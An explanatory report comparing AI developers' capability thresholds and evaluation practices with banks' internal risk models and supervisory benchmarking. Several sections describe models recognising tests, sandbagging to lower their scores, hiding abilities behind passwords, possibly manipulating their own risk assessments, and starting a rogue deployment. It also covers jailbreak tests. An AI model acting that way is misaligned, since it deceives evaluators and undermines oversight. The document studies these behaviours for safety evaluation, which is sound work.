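In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence from the company's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model. Participants used the model to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare earths, and graders marked the participants' reports.

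| Evidence | Result | Suggests that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of how long the work would take without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Closer to the threshold |
| Participants who thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 for bacteriophages, 14 of 16 for rare earths | Closer to the threshold |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 | Below the threshold |
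| Quality of the model's scientific judgement | Cited loosely relevant papers and overrated the novelty of small changes | Below the threshold |

The first two results suggest that the model saves a lot of time, though both are people's estimates, not timed comparisons with teams working without it. But the low feasibility scores suggest that the model can't substitute for a world-leading specialist, since a team with such a substitute should be able to produce a workable plan, and none of these teams came close. Some teams also had operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the software around the model. If so, their scores may understate what the model could do with better tools.

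The low feasibility scores and the poor judgement fit Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace a specialist. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks how high the scores would have had to be to change it. The quoted results include no cut-off, and one of, say, 6 out of 10 would be hard to justify without knowing how a team with a specialist and no AI would score.

Anthropic has also judged its models against their predecessors. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying" in that model. Such a list is useful because a later model has to overcome those weaknesses before it can qualify. But small improvements can add up to a large one without any single release standing out, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's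 method would catch the important step in advance.

The wording of the threshold probably mattered as much as the scores. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for advanced weapons covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The following month it judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, yet placed the model below CB-2. A model can help such actors a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. The same finding might well have put Mythos 5 over the threshold under the 2025 wording.

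For most users, however, crossing CB-2 might have changed little. Anthropic had already applied expanded biological safeguards to Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, none of which it considered to have crossed CB-2. It also released Mythos 5.2 in two versions. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore took much of the precaution its policy attaches to CB-2 without saying the model had crossed it. This is safer than waiting for a clear result, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to what the company will do.

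### The developer's choices beside the bank's

Each of the developer's main choices has a rough equivalent in a bank's internal ratings.

| Bank's choice | Limits on the bank | Developer's choice | Limits on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which default data to use | A minimum number of years | Which tasks to test | Anthropic names the kinds of risk but not the tests |
| How to calibrate to the economic cycle | Must include good and bad years | How much effort to put into elicitation | No common minimum for time, tools or computing power |
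| When a borrower counts as in default | A common 90-day rule, plus judgement | Which score counts as crossing | Often no published cut-off |
| How large a margin of conservatism to add | Required, but with no set figure | How large a safety margin to leave | No figure in Anthropic's current policy |

A bank can leave an old recession out of its model's data by arguing that its lending standards have changed, and a developer can leave a task out of its evaluations by arguing that the task is a poor guide to real danger. Either argument may be correct. But the bank's defaults are on record even if it doesn't use them, while a test that the developer never runs produces no record.

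A bank calibrating its default estimates and a developer eliciting a model's capabilities both have to decide which conditions the measurement should represent. A bank that calibrates mostly to good years will underestimate defaults over a full economic cycle, just as a developer that tests a model with simple prompts and a small budget will underestimate what a determined attacker could get from it. Banks can at least calibrate to past recessions, while developers have to guess how much time, money and skill an attacker would have.

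The definition of default and the cut-off score both turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. If a bank using the advanced approach counts fewer borrowers as defaulting, its loss given default (LGD) will usually rise as its probability of default (PD) falls. If a developer raises a cut-off far enough that the model falls below the threshold, no other measure rises to offset the change.

### Harm that has not yet happened

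Some of the difficulty comes from the events the thresholds describe. A bank estimates the probability of default, which happens to some borrowers every year. Even for a low-default portfolio, the bank knows what a default looks like and can use data from other lenders. Nobody has used an AI model to cause a biological attack on the scale of COVID-19, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how much a feasibility score of 3, or of 8, adds to the chance of one.

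Waiting solves this problem for a bank, whose records grow each year, but not for an AI developer. If no attack happens after a model's release, the model may have been incapable of helping, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. A threshold based on a model's ability rather than on harm avoids some of this uncertainty, because testers can compare people who have the model with people who do not. They can measure how much the model helps with a harmless task, but experts must still judge how far the result applies to work on a weapon.

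This problem is smaller in cybersecurity. Attacks are common, many leave evidence, and testers can use real software. A developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability has a reasonable chance of finding out, although perhaps too late to prevent the damage.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a question with an obvious scoring scheme, and may respond differently as a result. Measuring a loan, by contrast, does not make it perform better. Borrowers may tidy up their finances before they apply, but they cannot easily fake years of repayments.

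In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Models have become much more capable since then. In its current policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee the safety of models in high-stakes settings, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

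A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. If it does, it might behave better in a test of conduct than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse in a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) found that some models sandbagged on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the ability. This shows that a model can deliberately lower its own score, a possibility that bank supervisors never have to consider. However, the setting was artificial, and the result does not show that models hide dangerous skills in practice.

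More thorough elicitation can help. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless a prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Better prompts were enough for multiple-choice questions, but only further training recovered the best-hidden programming ability. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend such training as the default wherever testers can do it. They could tell when they had recovered an ability because they had hidden it themselves, but a developer testing a new model does not know whether the tests have missed an ability.

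The problem is harder if models also help produce the evidence about themselves. Anthropic writes in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it. The company recommends very high standards of evidence for that stage. Its August risk report already includes Claude's review of its assessment of misalignment risk.

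## What happened when banks rated the same borrowers

A bank's risk estimate and a developer's test result both depend on choices that outsiders can't judge from the result alone. Having several parties measure the same thing and comparing their answers can show how much those choices matter. The Basel Committee began a programme of these comparisons in 2012, and government AI institutes began to try something similar in 2024.

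### Why average risk weights prove little

The easiest figure to compare is a bank's average risk weight, which is its RWA divided by its total exposures. Averages differ widely between banks, but this may be because the banks lend to different borrowers, not because they rate the same borrower differently. Suppose two banks use identical models, and so rate every borrower the same, and lend only to companies with a PD of 0.1% or 1%. For loans like those in the earlier examples, the risk weights are about 30% and 92%. If one bank makes four-fifths of its loans to the safer companies, its average risk weight is 42%. If the other has the opposite mix, its average is 80%.

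Two banks can also report the same average even if they would rate the same borrower differently. One may have risky borrowers and optimistic estimates, while the other has safe borrowers and cautious estimates.

In a hypothetical portfolio exercise, the organiser gives many banks the same list of borrowers or trades, and each bank reports its own models' estimates for them. Because the assets are the same, any differences in the estimates must come from the banks' data, models and judgement, or from the rules of their national supervisors.

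The method only works for borrowers that many banks know well enough to rate, which in practice means governments, other banks and large companies. Most households and small businesses borrow from a local lender whose assessment other banks could not reproduce. The borrowers that many banks share also seldom default, so the exercise covers the loans for which banks have the least evidence for estimating risk.

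### The 2013 study of bank loans

The Basel Committee published its first study of loans, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book*, in July 2013. According to its summary, the Committee had supervisory data from more than 100 major banks, and 32 of the largest international banks also gave their estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies.

The full study, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), took a top-down approach, comparing the average risk weight at each of 100 banks. It found that differences in the mix of assets could explain up to three quarters of the variation. The Committee did not consider this part a problem, since a bank that chooses riskier assets is supposed to need more capital. The rest came partly from material differences in the practices of banks and supervisors.

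In the common-portfolio test, the 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they could report quite different PDs for the same borrower. A ranking is enough for many of a bank's own purposes, such as deciding which borrower should pay more interest. But the capital formula uses the level of the PD, so banks that agree on the ranking can still have very different capital requirements.

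The Committee expressed the disagreement as the change it would cause in a bank's capital ratio, starting from 10%. The change was no more than 1 percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, but as much as 2 points in either direction for the outliers. At those extremes, two banks with the same loans and capital of 10 could report ratios of 12% and 8%, because one calculated RWA of 83 and the other 125. The first could pay dividends freely, while the second would be at the minimum, with no buffer left.

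These figures are the extremes. They estimate each bank's overall ratio from a test portfolio, which assumes that the bank is as cautious or optimistic about its other borrowers as it is about those in the test. Still, almost a third of the banks differed by more than 1 point, and the entire buffer above the minimum is only 2.5 points.

Banks agreed most closely about companies and least about governments. The Committee thought scarce data might be one reason for the disagreement, especially over loss given default (LGD) for governments and banks.

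### Loans that several banks own

When banks rate a list of borrowers, they may not all be describing the same loan. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, avoided this problem by using syndicated loans, which several banks make together. Each bank's gain or loss on such a loan is proportional to its share. In May 2011, the Federal Reserve asked nine large American banks for the PDs and LGDs they had assigned to loans on their books, and 659 of the loans had estimates from at least two banks.

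The median PD was 0.36%. When two banks rated the same loan, their PDs were within 0.17 percentage points of each other about half the time, and more than one point apart in over a tenth of cases. A gap of 0.17 points is nearly half the median. For a loan like the one in the earlier example, raising the PD from 0.36% to 0.53% increases the risk weight from about 60% to 71%.

Firestone and Rezende then asked whether particular banks were consistently high or low, since a consistent tendency does not cancel out over a large portfolio as scattered disagreements partly do. They estimated each bank's average difference from the median bank, after adjusting for loan characteristics. Only three of the other eight banks had a statistically significant difference in PDs, while seven had one in LGDs. The lowest bank's LGDs were on average 12.8 percentage points below the median bank's, and the highest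 bank's were 17.4 points above.

| | LGD on a typical loan | Capital for a 100 million loan with a PD of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with the lowest LGDs | 27.9% | 4.6 million |
| Median bank | 40.7% | 6.7 million |
| Bank with the highest LGDs | 58.1% | 9.5 million |

The last column uses the formula for a 2.5-year loan to a large company. With the same portfolio and PDs, the most cautious bank would need about twice as much capital as the least cautious.

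There are several plausible reasons why LGDs differ more systematically than PDs. A bank can learn about PDs from all its borrowers, but about losses only from loans that defaulted. Rating agencies offered a benchmark for the PDs of large companies long before they offered one for recoveries. The rules also defined default more clearly than loss, so banks could legitimately differ on which interest rate to use for discounting late payments or whether to include very small loans. Banks even disagreed about basic facts: for 93 of the 659 loans, at least one bank reported collateral and another reported none.

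Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the banks. A bank that is good at recovering money from troubled companies should have lower LGDs than one that is bad at it, even on the same loan. Firestone and Rezende found some support for this: banks tended to hold smaller shares of the loans to which they gave higher LGDs, as they would if they believed their own estimates. But a bank would also hold more of a loan if a low LGD reduced the capital it required, and a bank that already holds a large share has more reason to find a low LGD. The data could not separate these explanations. None of the nine banks yet had permission to use the estimates to set its actual capital requirement, so the differences arose before the estimates could lower any bank's requirement, though all nine were preparing to use them that way.

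### Portfolios of trades

Trades are easier to standardise than loans because an organiser can specify a position exactly. Banks measure trading risk with value-at-risk (VaR), a model's estimate of the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. Supervisors multiply this figure by at least 3 to get a capital requirement.

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes the first trading exercise, in which fifteen international banks took part. Although most of the portfolios were simple, the highest and lowest risk-weighted assets (RWA) that banks reported differed substantially, and the multipliers accounted for about a quarter of the variation. A supervisor can raise a bank's multiplier, which usually makes its requirement more prudent but harder to compare with those of other banks.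 Supervisors typically did not disclose these decisions, so an investor could not tell whether a bank's RWA was high because its trades were risky or because its supervisor was stricter.

The Basel Committee repeated the exercise later that year with 17 banks and more complex trades. Its December report, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), gives a range of €8.6 million to €18.5 million for the capital requirement on a portfolio of the simpler trades. Adding the complex trades widened the range to €6.3–19.7 million, so the highest figure was about three times the lowest for the same positions on the same days. Supervisors' multipliers had become more alike by then, and nearly all of the variation came from the banks' own modelling.

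To find out which choices mattered, the Committee recalculated each bank's VaR with the same length of data history and the same treatment of two technical steps. The variation fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that banks calculated the portfolios would have made in the past. This suggests that a regulator could standardize the most visible choices and still leave most of the disagreement.

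Some banks had entered the test trades incorrectly, so the Committee asked about unusual results and removed those that the banks could not confirm or correct. Teams of supervisors from several countries also visited six of the banks to ask about their models.

The exercise illustrates why a test portfolio is a poor guide to a real one. For one type of complex trade, the rules set a minimum for a bank's modelled requirement. That minimum took effect in only 4 of 68 test results, but 4 of the 10 banks said it was taking effect for the trades they actually held.

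### Households and small businesses

The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covers 35 banks. Because banks have few household and small-business borrowers in common, the Committee compared each bank's estimates for these loans with what happened to its own borrowers, which the law firm Shearman describes as backtesting. On average, estimated probabilities of default (PDs) bore a reasonable relationship to actual default rates, but the relationship was weaker for loss given default (LGD) and other estimates. Individual banks were often much further off than the average, partly because of local circumstances.

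The 2016 study also looked at how 37 banks estimated EAD and found that their methods varied widely. Some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks had used data on one class of loans to justify estimates for an unrelated class. These problems are more serious than a wide range of results, which can come from reasonable disagreement. Supervisors could find them only by examining where the estimates came from, because a bank with unsupported estimates close to the median would have looked fine in a comparison of results.

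### What changed in Europe

EU law requires supervisors to compare banks' estimates every year, investigate any that differ greatly from those of other banks, and act if a bank's method understates its capital requirement without a good reason. The European Banking Authority's June 2026 report covers the longest period of these comparisons. For company loans, the range of banks' average estimated probabilities of default, excluding the most extreme banks, narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The middle half of banks stayed about as far apart, so the narrowing came from banks outside that group. Estimates of loss given default showed no clear trend.

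The EBA thinks the work of regulators and supervisors may explain the narrowing. The timing fits, since the EBA's programme to make models more alike began in 2016. But these figures compare each bank's average across its own borrowers, not estimates for the same borrowers, so the averages could also have converged because the banks' customers became more similar.

To compare banks more fairly, the EBA sorted them into four groups by their average default rates over ten years. Banks with higher default rates generally reported higher PDs, as they should. But the groups' PDs overlapped a great deal, and for company loans the two groups with the lowest default rates were hard to tell apart. The EBA also checked whether differences in collateral explained the variation in LGD. For company loans, the loan-to-collateral ratio explained only 15% of it. Some of the rest may reflect insolvency law,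 which makes it easier to recover money in some countries than in others.

National supervisors also assessed the estimates of 87 banks and considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several portfolios they judged 10–13% of estimates unjustifiably low, and they rarely judged more than 5% unjustifiably high. This imbalance is what one would expect if banks prefer lower requirements, although supervisors are also required by law to look for estimates that are too low.

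When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the data, they said in 49% of responses that they had not used it to identify new cases of underestimation. The EBA attributes this to supervisors often already dealing with the problem through other measures. That is plausible, given how many models banks were still rebuilding, and the comparison may be useful as a second check. But the responses suggest that supervisors learn about a weak model mainly by examining it, and seldom learn much new from a table of outliers.

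### Agreement is not accuracy

Comparing banks' ratings of the same borrowers shows how far the banks disagree, but not which of them is right. If every bank uses default data from the same mild decade, they can all report a PD of 0.5% for borrowers whose true PD is 1%, and the comparison will not reveal the error. For low-default portfolios, the error could take decades to become obvious.

Publishing the results can make this worse. Suppose the true PD of a group of borrowers is 1%, and five banks estimate it at 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1%. The median is 0.6%, so the one accurate bank is the furthest outlier. That bank has an incentive to lower its estimate, because doing so saves capital, and it can cite the median as justification. The lowest bank will come under pressure to raise its estimate, but only to 0.6%. If all five converge on the median, the variation disappears and the average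 estimate falls from 0.66% to 0.6%.

There is no proof that this has happened in Europe, but a narrower range of PDs would look the same whether banks had corrected their errors or copied each other. The Basel Committee had another reason not to want complete agreement, warning that the financial system could become less stable if all banks modelled risk in the same way. Banks with identical models would overlook the same danger at the same time. The Committee did not say how much variation would be acceptable.

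### Several evaluators testing one model

The closest AI equivalent of a borrower rated by many banks is a model tested by many evaluators. Because they all test the same model, differences in their results come from their methods. If every developer's model is given the same test, the differences come from the models instead. This is useful for comparing models, but it shows whether a developer is lenient in testing its own model only if someone compares the result with the developer's own result.

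The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a trial in November 2024. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They chose easy, well-known tests because they wanted to learn about the testing, not the model.

| Evaluator | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
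|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |

The first gap resulted from a mistake, or something close to one. The teams used similar prompts, but their software differed in how it extracted the answer from the model's response and in how long a response it allowed. They found the cause by sharing code and reading the model's responses together. After the correction, the share of problems Singapore counted as wrong fell from about 10% to 4%.

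The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team put in more effort. It asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. No team made an error, but the model would have reached a threshold of 80 only in the American test.

An evaluator should correct a fault in its software, but it has no reason to lower a score that it obtained through better prompts. If the scoring is sound, the highest score is the most informative about what a model can do, and an evaluator that scored well below it knows that it missed something. This is an advantage over the banks' exercise, in which nobody knows whether the highest or the lowest PD is closer to the truth and the median becomes the default reference.

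In 2025 the network moved on to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The International Network's *International joint testing exercise* describes two sets of tests. In one, participants checked in nine languages whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and compared two AI models' judgments of the results with those of people. The models disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time. They were more lenient in most languages because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

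In the other set, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models a series of hacking exercises and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text the models could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute measured large gains in 2026 when it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million. The results probably differ because the 2026 tests used stronger models and longer tasks. One of the models in the 2025 exercise tended to give up early, and the other used its extra tokens unproductively. The network warned at the time that more capable models might behave differently. A token limit that is more than enough for one generation of models can therefore be too low for the next.

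The hacking tests also had bugs in their simulated computers, which the models ran into on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable by other routes, but the scores may have been too low. People noticed the bugs by reading transcripts of what the models had done, and no comparison of scores would have revealed them. If every evaluator uses the same faulty environment or the same lenient judge, their results will agree and all be wrong, just as banks' PDs would be if they all relied on data from the same decade of few defaults.

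The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has turned some of these lessons into advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but not necessarily use the same prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. It also advises them to record each change they make to their method as they go, with the reason for it and its effect, and to check automated scoring against human judgement on a sample.

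This advice is sensible, but it covers the simplest kind of evaluation. The document leaves out, among other things, tests of agents, assessments that require experts, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Developers' decisions about biological weapons and cyberattacks depend heavily on these. The 2024 and 2025 exercises also compared public institutes with one another, not with a developer. They show that honest evaluators can differ by 10 points on an easy test, but not whether developers' own results tend to be low.

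### One set of tests for several developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on models the other had already released, after both had relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered (OpenAI, 2025).

In OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's Claude models kept to their original instructions as well as or slightly better than OpenAI's best models when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but in one jailbreak test the gap with o3 disappeared after OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's errors. On questions meant to provoke false statements, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up.

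Banks agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but AI developers' tests can rank the same model differently. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the OpenAI models it tested, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often agreed to help with misuse. Yet o4-mini did comparatively well in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The tests measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a model's reputation can depend on who chose the test.

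OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons. In one test, its testers had found the most effective prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and then replayed them to Claude. Claude did best, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the prompts targeted other models' weaknesses. A test of dangerous abilities could have a similar bias. If a developer has refined its prompts on its own model, a rival's model may score lower only because the prompts do not suit it.

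The exercise also had little to do with thresholds. It examined how models tend to behave, not the most dangerous things they can do, and it covered only models that were already public. Neither company used it to check the other's judgment of whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further in one respect, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the same independent evaluator, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

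The four companies had more control over the process than a bank has over a supervisor's comparison. Any of them could have left before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have said so. They could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't use the report to find an outlier, which is the main purpose of benchmarking banks. METR was open about these arrangements and explained that its work depends on good relations with developers.

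METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further exercise that ran from August to October 2026. It also lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. None of the 15 covers a Google or Meta model, so even the evaluator with the longest public record does not provide a common measure for all the main developers.

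### What a proper exercise would need

In a real equivalent of the banks' common portfolio, a model's developer and several outside evaluators would all test the same version of the model. The developer has to take part because its result decides which safeguards apply. Everyone would write down their methods in advance, as the network's members discussed after their first trial, and submit their results before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise an evaluator with an unusual result might adjust it to match the others.

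The evaluators would have to agree on what they were measuring. Banks can compare default probabilities because they broadly share a definition of default, but Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, while OpenAI's concerns helping novices. A common exercise could leave each company's threshold unchanged and have every evaluator measure something narrower, such as how many steps of a simulated attack the model completes. Evaluators would all use the same scoring but could choose their own prompts and tools. They would report results at several levels of spending so that readers could see whether the score was still rising.

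Researchers can also train an AI model to hide an ability, as Hofstätter and colleagues did, and see which evaluators find it. Bank supervisors have no equivalent, because nobody can create a borrower with a known PD. Including a few AI models with hidden abilities would test whether evaluators are accurate, not only whether they agree. The test would not be conclusive, since an ability hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody knows about.

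Keeping the test secret matters more for AI developers than for banks, because a bank that sees the test portfolio in advance can't make the borrowers any safer, while a developer can change the model being tested. If the training data include the test questions, the model may score higher than it should. A developer that wanted a low score on a dangerous ability could also train the model to fail those particular tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to limit the first problem, and this would also help with the second.

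The organiser would need the power to follow up. The Basel trading exercises were voluntary, but the supervisors who ran them could visit a bank and ask why its figure was odd. In the EU, banks that use internal models have to take part in the annual comparison. METR could persuade companies to join and stay, but not compel them. More evaluators would also help. Results from 32 banks show what is normal and which banks are far from it, but if one of three institutes gets an unusual result, either that institute or the other two could be wrong.

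A comparable exercise for AI evaluations would also have to be fast. The EBA's June 2026 report used data from the end of 2024. That 18-month delay does little harm when most of the loans and models are still in use. But Anthropic made threshold decisions on Mythos 5 in June 2026 and on Mythos 5.2 five months later. In 2024, the three institutes needed about two months to run a few easy tests on one public model and work out why their results differed.

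## Why self-reported risk tends to come out low

Banks that rate the same borrower differently may simply disagree about the risk, and their errors would then partly cancel out over a large portfolio. A worse possibility is that banks report less risk when doing so saves them more money.

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) explains how to distinguish honest modelling mistakes from models chosen to save capital. An honest mistake does not depend on what the bank gains from it. If demand for loans rises or the regulator raises capital requirements, each unit of capital a bank frees is worth more, so a bank that picks its model to save capital will switch to a more optimistic one, while a bank that is merely bad at modelling will keep making the same mistakes. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which the gain from reporting a low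 figure changes but the risk does not.

### German loans before and after approval

Germany introduced the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach in 2007, and 45 banks adopted it. They could not move all their loans at once, because supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank could have loans under both the IRB and the standardised approach. Its estimates of the probability of default (PD) affected the capital requirement for the IRB loans but not for the others.

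Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay to compare PD estimates for the same company in the same year. When a company borrows from two of these banks, one may have already moved its loan to the IRB approach while the other is waiting for approval. Both estimate the company's PD, but only the first saves capital by estimating it low. PDs were 22–29% lower under the IRB approach, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for each bank's general caution or optimism that year. For a loan with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

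The lower estimates might still have been more accurate. To check, Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans at these banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | IRB approach | Standardised approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Yearly default rate | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average loss rate recorded at default | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The IRB loans had lower PDs but defaulted slightly more often. An earlier working paper, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016), estimates that the PDs underpredicted defaults by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large error when the average PD is 1.8%.

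The interest rates suggest that the banks knew their PDs were too low. The banks charged more for IRB loans, even to the same company in the same year, although a lender that believed its low PD would have had reason to charge less. This evidence is weaker than the rest. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates by matching loan records with companies' accounts, which they could do for only a small subset of companies. A bank may also charge more because the borrower has few alternatives.

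Scarce data are a possible innocent explanation, but the standardised loans are evidence against it. Defaults cluster in bad years, so a bank with a short record has usually seen mostly good years and will tend to underestimate PDs. This should have affected the standardised loans more, since many of those portfolios were waiting for approval because the bank needed more data. Yet their PDs were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly above it in later years.

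The IRB estimates were too low in all five years, which included a downturn and a recovery. The recession does not explain this well either, because defaults should exceed a long-run average only in bad years. The data end in 2012, before the European rules that narrowed banks' modelling choices, so the bias may be smaller now.

### Where the bias was largest

Behn and colleagues also looked within the IRB loans, where every estimate affected capital but some banks had more to gain than others. Banks with less capital and banks that depended more on lending for their income reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year. Larger banks reported higher PDs, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

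The understatement was greatest for the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Sorting loans by reported PD exaggerates the contrast, because loans whose PDs are too low by chance tend to fall into the lowest group. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because it would also make the PDs in the highest group too high, and defaults exceeded the estimates there by a factor of 1.2.

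Errors in low default probabilities matter most for capital because the regulator's formula is steepest there. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About 70% of the increase came from the quarter of loans that appeared safest. The total is a rough estimate and may be too high if 2008–2012 was worse than average.

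The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. PDs for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than PDs for loans made in the year before it. When an existing loan moved to the IRB approach, its PD did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have lowered the PDs of loans they already held.

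A bank could understate its risk by omitting information that is hard to verify. For example, a loan officer who hears that a company may lose its main customer can leave this out of the rating, and a supervisor would struggle to find the omission. The bank would still be using the model the supervisor approved, but with incomplete information.

Bias can also arise without anyone leaving anything out. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.6%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.4%, and the truth is 1%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and be the one that lends. The credit register then shows a PD of 0.6%, although the banks were right on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this "winner's curse" may have contributed, but they point to the higher interest rates as a sign that it was not the only cause. The cause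 makes little difference to the bank's safety, since the bank has too little capital either way.

### American loans with several lenders

In the United States, Plosser and Santos compared the probabilities of default (PDs) that banks estimated when they owned parts of the same syndicated loan. They had quarterly PDs from 15 banks for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013, and measured how far each PD was from the median for that loan. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

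Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs). A Tier 1 ratio (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets) one percentage point lower was associated with PDs 0.07 points lower. Reverse causation would have produced the opposite pattern, because reporting lower PDs raises a bank's ratio.

A more plausible alternative is that banks differ in their attitudes to risk. Optimistic managers might both hold little capital and sincerely believe their borrowers are safe. Plosser and Santos tested this by following each bank over time, and found that the same bank reported lower PDs, relative to other banks, in quarters when its capital ratio was lower. A permanent difference in attitude cannot explain that, although a change of attitude within a bank could.

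Other explanations also fit less well. Poor modelling skill should make PDs inaccurate in both directions. Selective lending, where a bank holds only loans it considers unusually safe, does not easily explain why the pattern remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for the share of available loans each bank had joined. The pattern also appeared among banks that had arranged the loan, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and a relationship with the borrower.

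The link between low capital and low probabilities of default (PDs) was stronger for private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimates against. Low-capital banks' PDs also explained less of the variation in interest rates on the loans they arranged, apparently because those banks set prices using information they had left out of their PDs.

The best-known estimates of the bias's size come from the 2014 draft, which Plosser and Santos labelled preliminary. They found a gap in average probabilities of default of up to one percentage point between low- and high-capital banks, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%. The abstract of the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), repeats the main findings but not their size. The draft is therefore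 better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Unlike the German study, this one compares banks only with each other, so it does not show that the low-capital banks' estimates were wrong. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet set their capital requirements.

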